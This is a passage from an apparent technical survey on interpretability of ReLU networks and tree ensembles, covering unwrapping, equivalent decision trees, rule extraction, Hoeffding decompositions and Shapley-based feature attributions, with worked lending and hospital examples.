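Larger networks produce much longer lists. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) built a toolkit around the same derivation, which they call unwrapping. They applied it to two artificial datasets, Boston house prices, and credit data from a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO. For each, they trained the network on 80% of the data and counted the pieces that contained training cases.

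| Dataset | Cases | Features | Hidden layers | Pieces | Pieces with one case or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 2,000 | 1 | 4 × 40 units | 64 | – |
| Circles | 2,000 | 2 | 4 × 40 units | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 13 | 2 × 20 units | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | 9,871 | 35 | 4 × 40 units | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The FICO network used 7,423 local linear models for about 7,900 training cases, so nearly every borrower had a personal formula. Only about 130 pieces contained both good and bad risks. The formulas are still exact, since the network applies each of them. But a piece with a single borrower contains no evidence about how risk changes with income or debt, and Sudjianto and colleagues consider the formulas for such small pieces questionable. A loan officer can see from such a formula exactly what the network does, but can learn very little about whether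 it is right. Consistency within a piece also helps little, because two borrowers rarely share one.

The toolkit summarises the list with charts, one of which draws each local linear model as a line through its coefficients. If every line is above zero for a feature, raising that feature raises the score within each piece on the chart. Sudjianto and colleagues leave out pieces with only one case or one class, which they regard as a sign of overfitting. This leaves about 130 of the FICO network's 7,423 formulas. Showing that the network never reverses a feature's effect therefore requires checking the omitted pieces too, including those without any training cases.

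Another check is to apply each local linear model to all the training cases. The measure for the credit data is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad risk above a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The local models for several of the FICO network's largest pieces ranked borrowers poorly within their own piece but well across the whole dataset. These models had similar coefficients, which suggests that the network had split up a nearly linear relationship.

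### What merging removes

Sudjianto and colleagues also developed an algorithm to shorten the list. It first finds the centre of the training cases in each piece and links the piece to its nearest neighbours. It then groups linked pieces whose formulas have similar coefficients and merges groups with few cases, for example fewer than 30, into the nearest large group. Finally, it fits a new linear or logistic model to the actual outcomes in each group. They repeated the experiment 100 times on each dataset and averaged the results on test cases.

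| Dataset | Measure | Original network | After merging | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.28 |
| Circles | AUC (higher is better) | 0.9174 | 0.8720 | 9.38 |
| Boston house prices | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 3.95 |
| FICO credit data | AUC (higher is better) | 0.8002 | 0.8050 | 1.55 |

Merging made predictions worse on three of the four datasets. On the FICO data, the AUC rose by 0.0048, roughly half the typical variation between repetitions, so it is safest to treat accuracy as unchanged. In the run that Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate, merging left a single group, and the merged model was an ordinary logistic regression. They conclude that the deep network was too complicated for this dataset.

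This finding is useful, but it concerns the data rather than the network. The algorithm's last step discards the network's formulas and fits new ones to the outcomes, so the result no longer describes the original model exactly. It is also not strictly a surrogate model, because the algorithm does not fit it to the network's scores. Two models with an AUC of 0.80 can disagree about many individual borrowers. A bank that used the merged formulas to explain its network's decisions would therefore be explaining a different model. It could avoid this problem by using the merged model to make the decisions.

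When merging leaves several groups, each is a patchwork of the network's pieces, and the merged model still uses the original network to assign each case to a group. For example, merging reduced a home-lending model from 62 pieces to three groups. A person can read the formulas in such a model but still needs the network to determine which one applies to a given case.

Another procedure, flattening, removes this dependence by building a new network with one hidden layer and one unit per group. The merged formulas supply its initial weights, and further training adjusts them. On the FICO data, the flattened networks had an average AUC of 0.7962, compared with 0.7545 for networks of the same size trained from random weights.

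### Rearranging the pieces as a tree

The direct way to convert a ReLU network into an equivalent decision tree is to give each unit one level of the tree, which tests whether that unit is on. The tree for the two-unit network first tests whether x₁ + x₂ > 1, then whether x₁ > x₂, so it has four leaves. Adding the third ReLU unit doubles the leaves to eight, but three of them are unreachable. For example, if the first two units are off, the third unit's weighted sum is zero, so the third unit can't be on.

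The full tree for a network with N hidden units has 2ᴺ leaves. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that avoids building most of them. RENTT runs the available data through the network one layer at a time and records which activation patterns occur. It adds branches only for these patterns, so the tree cannot have more leaves than there are cases in the data. It calculates the test at each branch by the matrix multiplication described above.

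On three small classification datasets, the researchers compared RENTT with an exact method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020. RENTT's memory use grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.7 to 1.9, while the exponent for the older method was 8.6 to 8.7. Doubling the number of units therefore multiplied memory use by three to four for RENTT and by about 400 for the older method. Running time grew with an exponent of 1.3 to 1.5 for RENTT and about 19 for the older method.

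The test computer had 96 gigabytes of memory and could not run the older method on larger networks. By extending the fitted curves, Monke and colleagues estimate that for 10,000 hidden units, RENTT would need 31 to 630 gigabytes and 3 to 30 minutes, while the older method would take far longer than the age of the universe. In their experiments using the trees to produce explanations, most networks had 12 hidden units and the largest had 96.

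These savings leave the tree incomplete. It reproduces the network's outputs, up to rounding error, for the cases used to build it, but it has no branch for a new case whose activation pattern did not occur among them. Someone then has to go back to the original network to add one. To be exact for every possible input, the tree would have to keep all patterns that some input could produce, which takes much more time and memory. The derivation also covers image and sequence networks, but the published software handles only fully connected ones.

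The resulting tree is not readable in the way a small decision tree is, because each test uses a weighted sum of all the features rather than a single feature such as income. These sums seldom have a plain meaning, and changing one feature changes every sum on the path. For the FICO network, a path would have 160 tests with 35 weights each. Following it by hand and then applying the formula in the leaf would take about 5,600 multiplications, compared with 6,240 to run the network directly, so the conversion barely improves simulatability.

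Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand. They instead use them to get exact feature scores, which they compare with those from LIME and SHAP. The trees can also help people find problems, because the number of cases in each leaf can show where in the input space the network has had little training. Some of the converted networks applied a single linear model to all the data, which suggests that a simpler model would have been enough.

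### Listing every piece

OpenBox, unwrapping and RENTT all start from data. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists every piece of a network, including pieces in which no case has ever occurred. It applies to networks whose features lie between 0 and 1 and whose last layer clips the output to the same range.

The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and tries both states of each unit. At every step it solves a linear optimisation problem to check whether any input satisfies all the inequalities so far, and it drops the combination if none does. Preto and Finger's example network has two hidden units and an output that can be 0, 1 or in between, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, but only four cover an area. The final list gives the formula for each remaining piece and matches the network's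 output exactly for every input.

A full list of a network's linear models could answer questions that a sample of cases leaves open, such as whether a higher income ever lowers the score. But a network can have so many pieces that the list's length is an obstacle. Preto and Finger measured this length for randomly generated networks of different depths and widths. They did not use trained networks, so their experiments do not show how long the list would be for a model in use.

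A complete list can sometimes take a form without any borders. The two-unit network's output, for example, is

max( min(0, −x₁ + x₂), min(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) ).

A person can evaluate it without determining which piece a point is in. They work out four numbers, take the smaller of each pair, and then take the larger of the two results. At x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.5, the numbers are 0, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, so the output is 0.3.

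Preto and Finger call this a lattice representation and give a condition under which their list converts into one quickly. For any two pieces, the list must contain a formula that is nowhere above the first piece's formula within the first piece, and nowhere below the second piece's formula within the second. If the condition fails, splitting the pieces further eventually satisfies it but makes the list longer. The lattice representation can then be converted into Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. The main use of these forms so far is formal verification, in which software checks whether a network, such as one for aircraft collision warnings, always satisfies a stated property. A form that works for this software may still be far too long for a person to understand.

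### Keeping part of the formula

A researcher can also shorten the explanation of a single formula instead of reducing the number of formulas. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) break a local linear model into contributions from paths. The simplest kind of path runs from the features to the output through one unit in each hidden layer. If all its units are on, it contributes a linear formula whose coefficients are the products of the weights along the path. Adding up these formulas, along with constants from the later layers, gives the exact local linear model.

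In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit is a path. At x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.5, the path through h₁ contributes 0.6 to the two-unit network's output, and the path through h₂ contributes −0.3. Four layers of 40 units have 2.56 million such paths, so an explanation has to leave most of them out. The algorithm works backwards from the last hidden layer. In each layer, it keeps a limited number of units, those that most raise the predicted class's score relative to the others. The contribution of the chosen paths is exact, but the choice is a heuristic, and the explanation is only part of the formula the network applies.

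Lim and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights that is much larger than the networks in the other experiments. They adapted it to ten classes of photographs. In a photograph of a fox, separate paths highlighted the eyes and the ears. The network mislabelled a photograph of a praying mantis as a prison, and the chosen paths highlighted a background that resembled bars.

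They also measured how well different explanations rank the pixels of an image. An insertion test reveals the pixels in order of their supposed importance, and a high score means that the network recognises the image early. The chosen paths scored 0.936, and the full local linear model, with each weight multiplied by its pixel value, scored 0.883. The best competing method scored 0.928. A deletion test removes the pixels in the same order, so lower scores are better. The chosen paths scored 0.179 and the full local linear model 0.215, but a different competing method did best, with 0.168.

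The exact formula's poorer results are not very surprising, because the formula describes only the piece where the original image lies, and revealing or removing many pixels takes the image across many borders. An explanation can be exact within one piece and still be a poor guide to such large changes.

However, leaving out paths can mislead people about the effects of small changes. Lim and colleagues illustrate their method with a small network in which two paths are active at the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4. One contributes −x₁ + x₂, the other contributes −x₁ − x₂ + 4, and the network adds a constant of 1. They regard the complete formula as a mixed message because the first path supports the predicted class and the second opposes it, so they keep only the first. Someone using that path alone would expect a small increase in x₂ to raise the score. But the score would not change, because the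 two x₂ terms cancel and the formula the network actually applies is −2x₁ + 5.

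## Can a tree ensemble be reduced to something a person can read?

In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman graded random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He called tracing how 100 trees had reached a vote "a Herculean task", in a passage that Liu and colleagues quote. Researchers have since tried to make ensembles readable by converting them into one equivalent tree, selecting a few of their rules, showing representative trees, and splitting their output into charts that each show one or two features.

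### Why reading each tree is not enough

Suppose a lender adds up the points from two small trees. The first gives 6 points to applicants with an income above €40,000 and a debt of at most €30,000. The second gives 3 points to applicants with an income above €60,000 and a debt of at most €50,000. Each tree gives all other applicants 0 points. The lender approves anyone with at least 3 points.

Each tree marks out one box on a chart of income against debt, and the two boxes overlap. An applicant with an income of 65 and a debt of 25 is in both boxes and scores 9. That score appears in neither tree. The piece where it holds takes its income limit from the second tree and its debt limit from the first, so a reader has to lay one box over the other:

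| | Income up to 40 | Income 40 to 60 | Income above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt up to 30 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Debt 30 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Debt above 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader can do this in a minute with two trees, but with 100 trees they would have to find the applicant's box in every tree, add up 100 numbers, and work out which of the many limits matter.

### One equivalent tree

Breiman and Shang (1996) used an ensemble to label artificial cases and then trained a single tree on them. The result, which they called a born-again tree, only approximates the ensemble. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) looked for the smallest tree that makes the same decision as the ensemble for every possible input.

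With such a tree, the lender follows three rules. It refuses applicants with incomes up to 40. For incomes between 40 and 60, it approves debts up to 30, and for higher incomes, it approves debts up to 50. The tree has five leaves, compared with six in the two original trees combined, and the reader doesn't have to add up points. However, it reproduces only the decisions, so it doesn't distinguish an applicant with 3 points from one with 9.

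The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing the answers. It works on regions, which are rectangular blocks of neighbouring cells in a table like the one above:

1. If the ensemble makes the same decision in every cell of a region, one leaf is enough and the depth is 0.
2. Otherwise, try each threshold inside the region as the first split. The depth is then one more than the larger of the depths of the two parts.
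3. Keep the split with the smallest depth and store the answer, because the same region will come up again.

In the lender's case, splitting first at an income of 40 separates a region where every applicant is refused (depth 0) from a region that needs two more questions (depth 2). The whole tree has depth 3, and no other first split gives a shallower one.

The search is difficult because there can be so many regions. The lender's nine cells form 36 regions, but ten features with nine thresholds each give about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The algorithm can skip most of them because a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so no method can be fast for all ensembles unless the standard assumption that P ≠ NP is wrong. Such a method would also quickly solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination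 of true and false values satisfies a formula made of three-part clauses. Even checking that a given tree always agrees with the ensemble is NP-hard.

The tests of the algorithm used random forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives the number of leaves, averaged over ten training runs. The pruned trees come from the trees with the smallest depth.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Equivalent tree, smallest depth | Equivalent tree, fewest leaves | After pruning |
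|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

When the algorithm minimised the number of leaves, the equivalent tree was smaller than the forest on three datasets and larger on the other three. Even a large equivalent tree makes single decisions easier to follow. The trees with the smallest depth were 9.3 questions deep on average, whereas following all ten trees of a forest can take 30 questions. To understand the whole breast cancer model, a person would still have to read at least 890 leaves.

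Many of these leaves cover combinations of features that never occur, such as pregnant men. Pruning removes every split that has training cases on only one side. This reduced the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, and test accuracy stayed the same to three decimal places on four of the six datasets. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned trees must have disagreed with the forests about some patients.

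The lender's tree shows how this can happen. If no training case had both an income above 60 and a debt above 50, pruning would delete the question about debt for high earners. The pruned tree would then approve a later applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 80, although the ensemble would refuse that applicant.

Finding the tree with the smallest depth took 39 seconds on the breast cancer data and less than a second on the other datasets, but the time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still matches the ensemble exactly but doesn't guarantee the smallest tree. Its trees were 23% deeper on average and had 20% more leaves. The experiments that measured tree size used forests of only ten shallow trees, whereas forests in practice often have hundreds of deep ones.

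Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, fix the size of their tree in advance, making it no deeper than the trees in the ensemble. They use an optimisation program to choose splits that match the ensemble's predictions on as many training cases as possible. Each split can combine several features, which makes a shallow tree more flexible but each split harder to read.

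### A short list of rules

A rule is a path from a tree's first question to a later point in the tree, such as "income above 40 and debt at most 30". Each rule contributes a fixed amount for every case that satisfies it. Liu and colleagues' algorithm considers all the rules in a trained ensemble, selects a few, and weights them so that their sum comes as close as possible to the actual outcomes. The user sets a limit on the number of rules, or on the number of conditions or features in them.

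The new method can end a selected rule partway down a tree, so a path with six conditions may become a rule with two. Earlier methods could select rules from an ensemble but couldn't shorten them. Shortening rules made the biggest difference for deep trees. The new method's R² (the share of variation a model explains) was about 50% higher than the best earlier method's with trees seven questions deep, and 8% higher with trees three questions deep.

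Ten rules selected from the household income ensemble described at the start explained 50% of the variation in new cases, while all 32,000 rules explained 55%. Across 25 datasets, ten-rule models lost a median of around 10% of the original ensemble's R².

In a hospital example, the task was to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care, using data from their first 24 hours. There were 21,023 admissions and 217 features. An ensemble of 1,000 trees had an R² of 0.32, ten extracted rules had 0.31, and a single ordinary tree had 0.21. Liu and colleagues present the ten rules as a scorecard, similar to those that doctors and judges already use. A reader starts with the average stay and adds the contribution of each rule that applies. Three of the rules are:

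- The patient was on mechanical ventilation, had no non-invasive ventilation and was not admitted to the cardiac surgery recovery unit: +2.35 days.
- The highest plateau pressure, a ventilator reading, was at most 23.35: −1.82 days.
- The patient had at most seven distinct diagnosis codes: −0.85 days.

If only these three apply, the prediction is 2.35 − 1.82 − 0.85 = −0.32, or about a third of a day less than average. Anyone can do this calculation, which makes the scorecard simulatable in Lipton's sense.

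It is still a different model from the ensemble. The algorithm fits the weights to the patients' actual stays, not to the ensemble's predictions. Both models leave more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, so they can be almost equally accurate and still disagree considerably about a particular patient.

### Representative trees and groups of trees

Small changes in the training data can greatly alter which features an ordinary single tree uses. A doctor who learns from one tree that kidney function matters may find that the next version doesn't use it. An artificial representative tree takes its splits from a forest to avoid this problem.

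*Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that builds such a tree. The algorithm collects the splits in the forest and makes every possible one-split tree from them. It measures each one's average distance from all the trees in the forest, for example by comparing the features they use or their predictions, and keeps the closest. It then adds splits in the same way until the average distance stops falling.

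Artificial representative trees were developed to explain forests, but Mairhöfer and colleagues use them to make the predictions. They also give each leaf a range of likely outcomes, calculated from the errors on held-out cases in that leaf. They compared the method with ordinary trees on simulated data, 21 benchmark datasets and a US health survey of 3,683 people, where they predicted a measure of long-term blood sugar.

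On the survey data, they repeated the training 200 times on different subsets. The representative trees used the same seven features every time. Ordinary trees always included the two features that the forest used most, but most of the other features appeared in only some of them. The ordinary trees predicted blood sugar somewhat more accurately, and their predictions were about as stable. The representative trees' advantage was therefore a more stable explanation, as expected, since the algorithm chose splits to match the features that the forest used. The comparison did not include the forest's accuracy, so it does not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by replacing the forest with a single tree.

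In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) argue that a single summary tree can hide rare but meaningful decision paths. Their software groups similar trees and displays one actual tree from each group, with charts of the features and rules that the whole group uses. To compare two trees, it writes each rule as one interval per feature and matches it to the closest rule in the other tree that predicts the same class. If one rule covers incomes from 0 to 40 and the other from 0 to 50, they share 40 of the 50 units in the longer interval, so their distance on income is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. The software averages these distances over all features and rules. Two trees that contain the same rules have a distance of zero, even if their questions come in a different order.

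They applied the software to a forest that used nine measurements to identify six types of glass, with 84% accuracy. In two groups of trees, every tree split first on barium and could classify many samples after very few questions. In another group, many trees began with magnesium or sodium, and the rules were more complicated. A single representative tree could have shown only one of these patterns.

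Two experts who tried the software could identify the most important features and the class the forest most often got wrong. They were unsure whether they had found all the reasons for the errors, and one couldn't judge how well the groups represented the forest. The software displays the forest's real trees, but a reader who understands each group still has to combine the votes to get a prediction.

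### Main effects and interactions

When every tree in an ensemble uses only one feature, one chart per feature describes the whole model. If trees combine features, additional charts for pairs of features can hold what the single charts miss. This approach goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who published it in 1948. For the lender it gives

score = average + effect of income + effect of debt + interaction of income and debt.

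Suppose the nine cells of the lender's table contain equal numbers of applicants and the average score is therefore 2. Applicants with an income above 60 average 4 points, so the effect of such an income is +2. The effects of the two lower income bands are −2 and 0. In the same way, the effects of the three debt bands, from lowest to highest, are +3, −1 and −2. The interaction is whatever remains:

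| Interaction | Income up to 40 | Income 40 to 60 | Income above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt up to 30 | −3 | +1 | +2 |
| Debt 30 to 50 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Debt above 50 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

The applicant with an income of 65 and a debt of 25 gets 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 9, as before. Each row and column of the interaction table adds up to zero, so the table contains no effect of income or debt alone.

Simple averages no longer work when features are correlated. If people with high incomes also tend to have large debts, the average score of high earners mixes the effect of income with that of debt. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) handles this with a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. Within each band of income, the interaction between income and debt must average zero over the cases that occur there, and the same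 applies to each band of debt. The separate effects of income and debt may still be correlated. Only one decomposition meets this condition, and it includes an interaction only if simpler effects can't produce the same output.

Correlation between features can change their main effects, as the product x₁x₂ shows. Suppose both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. When x₁ is far from zero, x₂ tends to have the same sign, so x₁ alone predicts part of the product. The decomposition therefore gives each feature a main effect of 0.4(x² − 1) and treats only the remainder as an interaction. Without the correlation, both main effects would be zero. The charts thus depend on the population as well as the model, and can change when the applicants change even if every tree stays the same.

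The TreeHFD algorithm estimates these charts from the trees and a sample of data. For each tree, it divides the charts into intervals and cells at the tree's thresholds for each feature. It then chooses a value for each interval and cell so that the charts add up to the tree's output as closely as possible and the required averages stay near zero. Finally, it adds up the charts of all the trees. By default, it leaves out interactions of three or more features.

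Bénard tested the algorithm on boosted ensembles for nine public datasets. The charts missed between 0.1% and 3% of the variance in the ensembles' output. Missing 1% of the variance means a typical error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation, which is small on a chart but enough to change a decision near a cutoff.

The charts were informative. In a model of bicycle rentals, demand peaked at commuting times, but the chart that combined hour and day of the week showed a midday peak at weekends. In a model of Californian house prices, the chart for longitude peaked clearly at the San Francisco Bay Area. The interaction of longitude and latitude accounted for 4% of the variance in the output. It accounted for 16% in a decomposition that uses Shapley values, because that decomposition left part of the main effects in the interaction.

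The decomposition can produce too many charts to read. With one for each feature and one for each pair, eight features give up to 36 charts, and the 81 features in one of the nine datasets give up to 3,321. Computing time also grows quickly with the depth of the trees. For random forests with deep trees, TreeHFD can remove the lower splits first, but the charts then describe a simplified forest. An accurate decomposition also reproduces the ensemble's mistakes. On a nutrition dataset, the ensemble explained only 20% of the variation, and the charts included patterns it had picked up from noise.

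### The deployed model or a replacement?

These methods differ in whether a reader sees the model that makes the decisions or a substitute for it.

| Method | What the reader sees | Agreement with the ensemble | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalent tree | The deployed model's decisions, without its scores | Complete | Hundreds of leaves, even for ten small trees |
| Pruned equivalent tree | A replacement | Guaranteed only for the training cases | Possible errors on unusual cases |
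| Selected rules | A replacement | Not an aim of the fitting | About 10% of R² with ten rules |
| Representative tree | A replacement | Similar features or predictions | Sometimes less accurate than an ordinary tree |
| Grouped trees | The deployed model's trees, without their combined vote | Exact for each tree shown | Several groups to compare |
| TreeHFD charts | The deployed model, approximately | 97% to 99.9% of the output's variance | Up to thousands of charts |

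A simpler model works well as a replacement if its owner also uses it to make the decisions, as with the merged formulas for the credit network. The ten-rule scorecard's R² was only 0.01 lower than that of the 1,000-tree ensemble, and doctors could check each rule against what they know about patients, so a hospital would need a good reason to keep the ensemble.

A replacement can also be enough for someone who wants to learn about the world rather than check a model. Breiman wrote in his 2001 essay that the point of a model is to get useful information about how the features relate to the outcome. For that purpose, the important measure is accuracy, or agreement with the actual outcomes. Di Teodoro and colleagues list accuracy separately from fidelity, which is agreement with the ensemble.

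Anyone who has to explain or audit an ensemble's decisions needs fidelity. Suppose the lender keeps its two trees but gives its staff a shorter rule that approves applicants with an income above 40 and a debt of at most 30. The ensemble also approves everyone with an income above 60 and a debt between 30 and 50. If this group makes up 2% of applicants, the rule agrees with the ensemble 98% of the time but is wrong about everyone in the group. If those loans often went unpaid, staff who read only the short rule would not know that the lender was granting them.

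A reader can't tell this from 98% agreement, because errors scattered across all kinds of applicants could produce the same figure. If the ensemble is small enough to have an exact equivalent tree, a computer can compare that tree with the short rule leaf by leaf and list every group on which they disagree.

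## What do feature scores such as gradients, LIME and SHAP say about a model made of pieces?

An analyst can use feature attributions to explain one prediction without replacing the model or listing its pieces. Each feature gets one number for how much it contributed, so a credit score based on 30 features gets 30 numbers, however many pieces the model has. The common methods for calculating these numbers all reduce to the slopes of the local linear model, sometimes multiplied by a distance from a reference point, as long as the calculation stays within one piece of a ReLU network. They give different answers once the calculation crosses into another piece.

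### Four scores for a single unit

The network f = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) has one unit. At the point (1, 1) the weighted sum is 1, so the unit is on and the output is 1. At (0.6, 0.6) the sum is −0.2, so the unit is off and the output is 0.

The gradient is the list of slopes at the input. In a ReLU network, these are the weights of the local linear model, here (2, 1) at the first point and (0, 0) at the second. These slopes apply only within the current piece. You can't tell from the zeros at (0.6, 0.6) that raising x₁ by more than 0.1 switches the unit on.

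LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits its simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, usually giving nearby copies more weight. In a simplified version with nine equally weighted copies, each feature is lowered by 0.4, left alone or raised by 0.4. Around (1, 1), one copy crosses the border, and the fitted slopes are 1.92 and 0.92. Around (0.6, 0.6), four copies switch the unit on, and the slopes are 0.75 and 0.42. With steps of 0.05 around the same point, every copy stays in the flat piece and both slopes are zero, so whether the features seem to matter there depends on the size of the neighbourhood.

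Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, require a baseline input x′ for comparison. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average slope on xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x.

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the weighted sum at the point (t, t) is 3t − 2, so the unit is on only for the last third of the line. The average slopes along the line are 2/3 and 1/3, and multiplying each by the distance its input moves, which is 1, leaves them unchanged.

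Shapley values also depend on a baseline, but the features switch from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. The output is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1), so whichever feature switches second gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 1/2. x₁ gets no extra credit for its larger weight, because neither feature can switch the unit on alone.

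| Score | Question it answers | At (1, 1) | At (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | What would a small change do? | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LIME, steps of 0.4 | Which linear model best fits the outputs nearby? | (1.92, 0.92) | (0.75, 0.42) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | What happens as all features move together from the baseline? | (2/3, 1/3) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | What happens as features switch one by one, on average over all orders? | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

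The baseline matters as much as the method. The model outputs 0 for an applicant at (0.6, 0.6) and also for the baseline (0, 0), so the applicant learns nothing from comparing the two. If the baseline is instead a successful applicant at (1, 1), the integrated gradients are −2/3 and −1/3, and the Shapley values are −0.7 and −0.3. Each pair sums to −1, the difference between the two applicants' outputs.

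### Trees have no useful slopes

In an ordinary tree ensemble, the gradient is zero inside every piece and doesn't exist at the borders. Integrated gradients average these zeros, so they give every feature a score of zero even when the baseline and the input have very different outputs. LIME and Shapley values still work because they need only the model's outputs.

An analyst can also measure slopes over larger steps. In the lender's boosted trees from the first section, a person with low debt scores 15 at an income of 45 thousand euros and 28 at 65 thousand, an average of 0.65 points per thousand. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) takes this approach with random forests, using steps of one standard deviation for each numeric feature. It uses the slopes to build a simple approximation to the forest, which helps reduce random error in estimated Shapley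 values. Because such large steps may cross many borders, these slopes don't predict the effect of a small change.

### What fills in for a missing feature?

A single baseline is an arbitrary choice, so SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, compares each case with a whole population. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the other features vary. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

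φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The average v(S) has two common definitions. Marginal Shapley values draw the missing features from the whole population, regardless of the values already fixed. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from cases that share those fixed values. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, both 0 for half the population and both 1 for the other half, and the model's output is x₁. For a case with both features at 1, the marginal scores are (0.5, 0) and the conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25). x₂ gets a nonzero conditional score even though the model never uses it, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

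*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes marginal scores as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data. Marginal scores suit a bank that wants to know which inputs its model uses, and they are much easier to compute. But calculating them here requires evaluating the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where no real case exists. In a network with trillions of pieces, such mixed inputs often land in pieces that contain no real applicants, and the formulas in those pieces affect real applicants' feature scores.

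The same problem limits the usefulness of a single local linear model. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* notes that exact Shapley values can be computed from explicit formulas for the pieces, but the calculation needs the formula for every piece that the mixed inputs reach. For the single unit, using only the formula at (1, 1) would give scores of 2 and 1, which add up to three times the actual difference in output.

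### How TreeSHAP works

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for tree ensembles without the direct formula's long sum over sets of features. It can handle each tree separately because the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. Within a tree, it processes all the sets of features together as it moves down the branches.

The original, path-dependent version of TreeSHAP uses only the tree itself. When a question is about a feature in S, the algorithm follows the applicant's answer; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The interventional version combines the applicant with each case in a background dataset and averages the results to estimate the marginal Shapley values.

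For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, the path-dependent version takes a number of steps proportional to 1,000 × 64 × 6², or 2.3 million. With 200 background cases, the interventional version takes a number proportional to 1,000 × 64 × 200, or 12.8 million. Halving the typical error of the interventional version takes four times as many background cases. Filom and colleagues found a faster method for the symmetric trees of the CatBoost library, in which all questions at the same level are identical. All cases in a leaf of such a tree have the same marginal Shapley values, so a computer can calculate a table for each tree in advance from the whole training set, then look up each new case.

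The path-dependent version has a serious flaw, which Filom and colleagues demonstrate with two trees that compute exactly the same function. The output is 2.03 when x₂ is negative. When x₂ is positive, it is 1 if x₁ is negative and 2 otherwise. One tree asks about x₂ first and the other asks about x₁ first. With the population shares in their example, the scores for a case with negative x₁ and positive x₂ are:

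| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that starts with x₂ | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that starts with x₁ | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal Shapley values, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Each of the three rows adds up to −0.740, the difference between this case's output and the average. For 27% of the population, the feature that appears to lower the output most depends on which of the two trees the training algorithm built. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees would score almost equally on the usual training criteria. More data would not fix this, because the path-dependent scores don't converge to either the marginal or the conditional ones.

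A bank that sends declined applicants the main reasons for the decision would do better to use the interventional version, because its expected scores depend only on the model's outputs and the background data. Still, Bénard found experimentally that TreeSHAP's results are closely related to the decomposition into main effects and interactions described in the previous section, although they are noisier and can mix the two.

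### The scores have borders of their own

Filom and colleagues proved that a decision tree's marginal Shapley values are constant within each cell of a grid. The grid comes from extending every threshold in the tree across the whole input space, so it can divide a single leaf into several cells. Two cases in the same leaf can therefore get different explanations.

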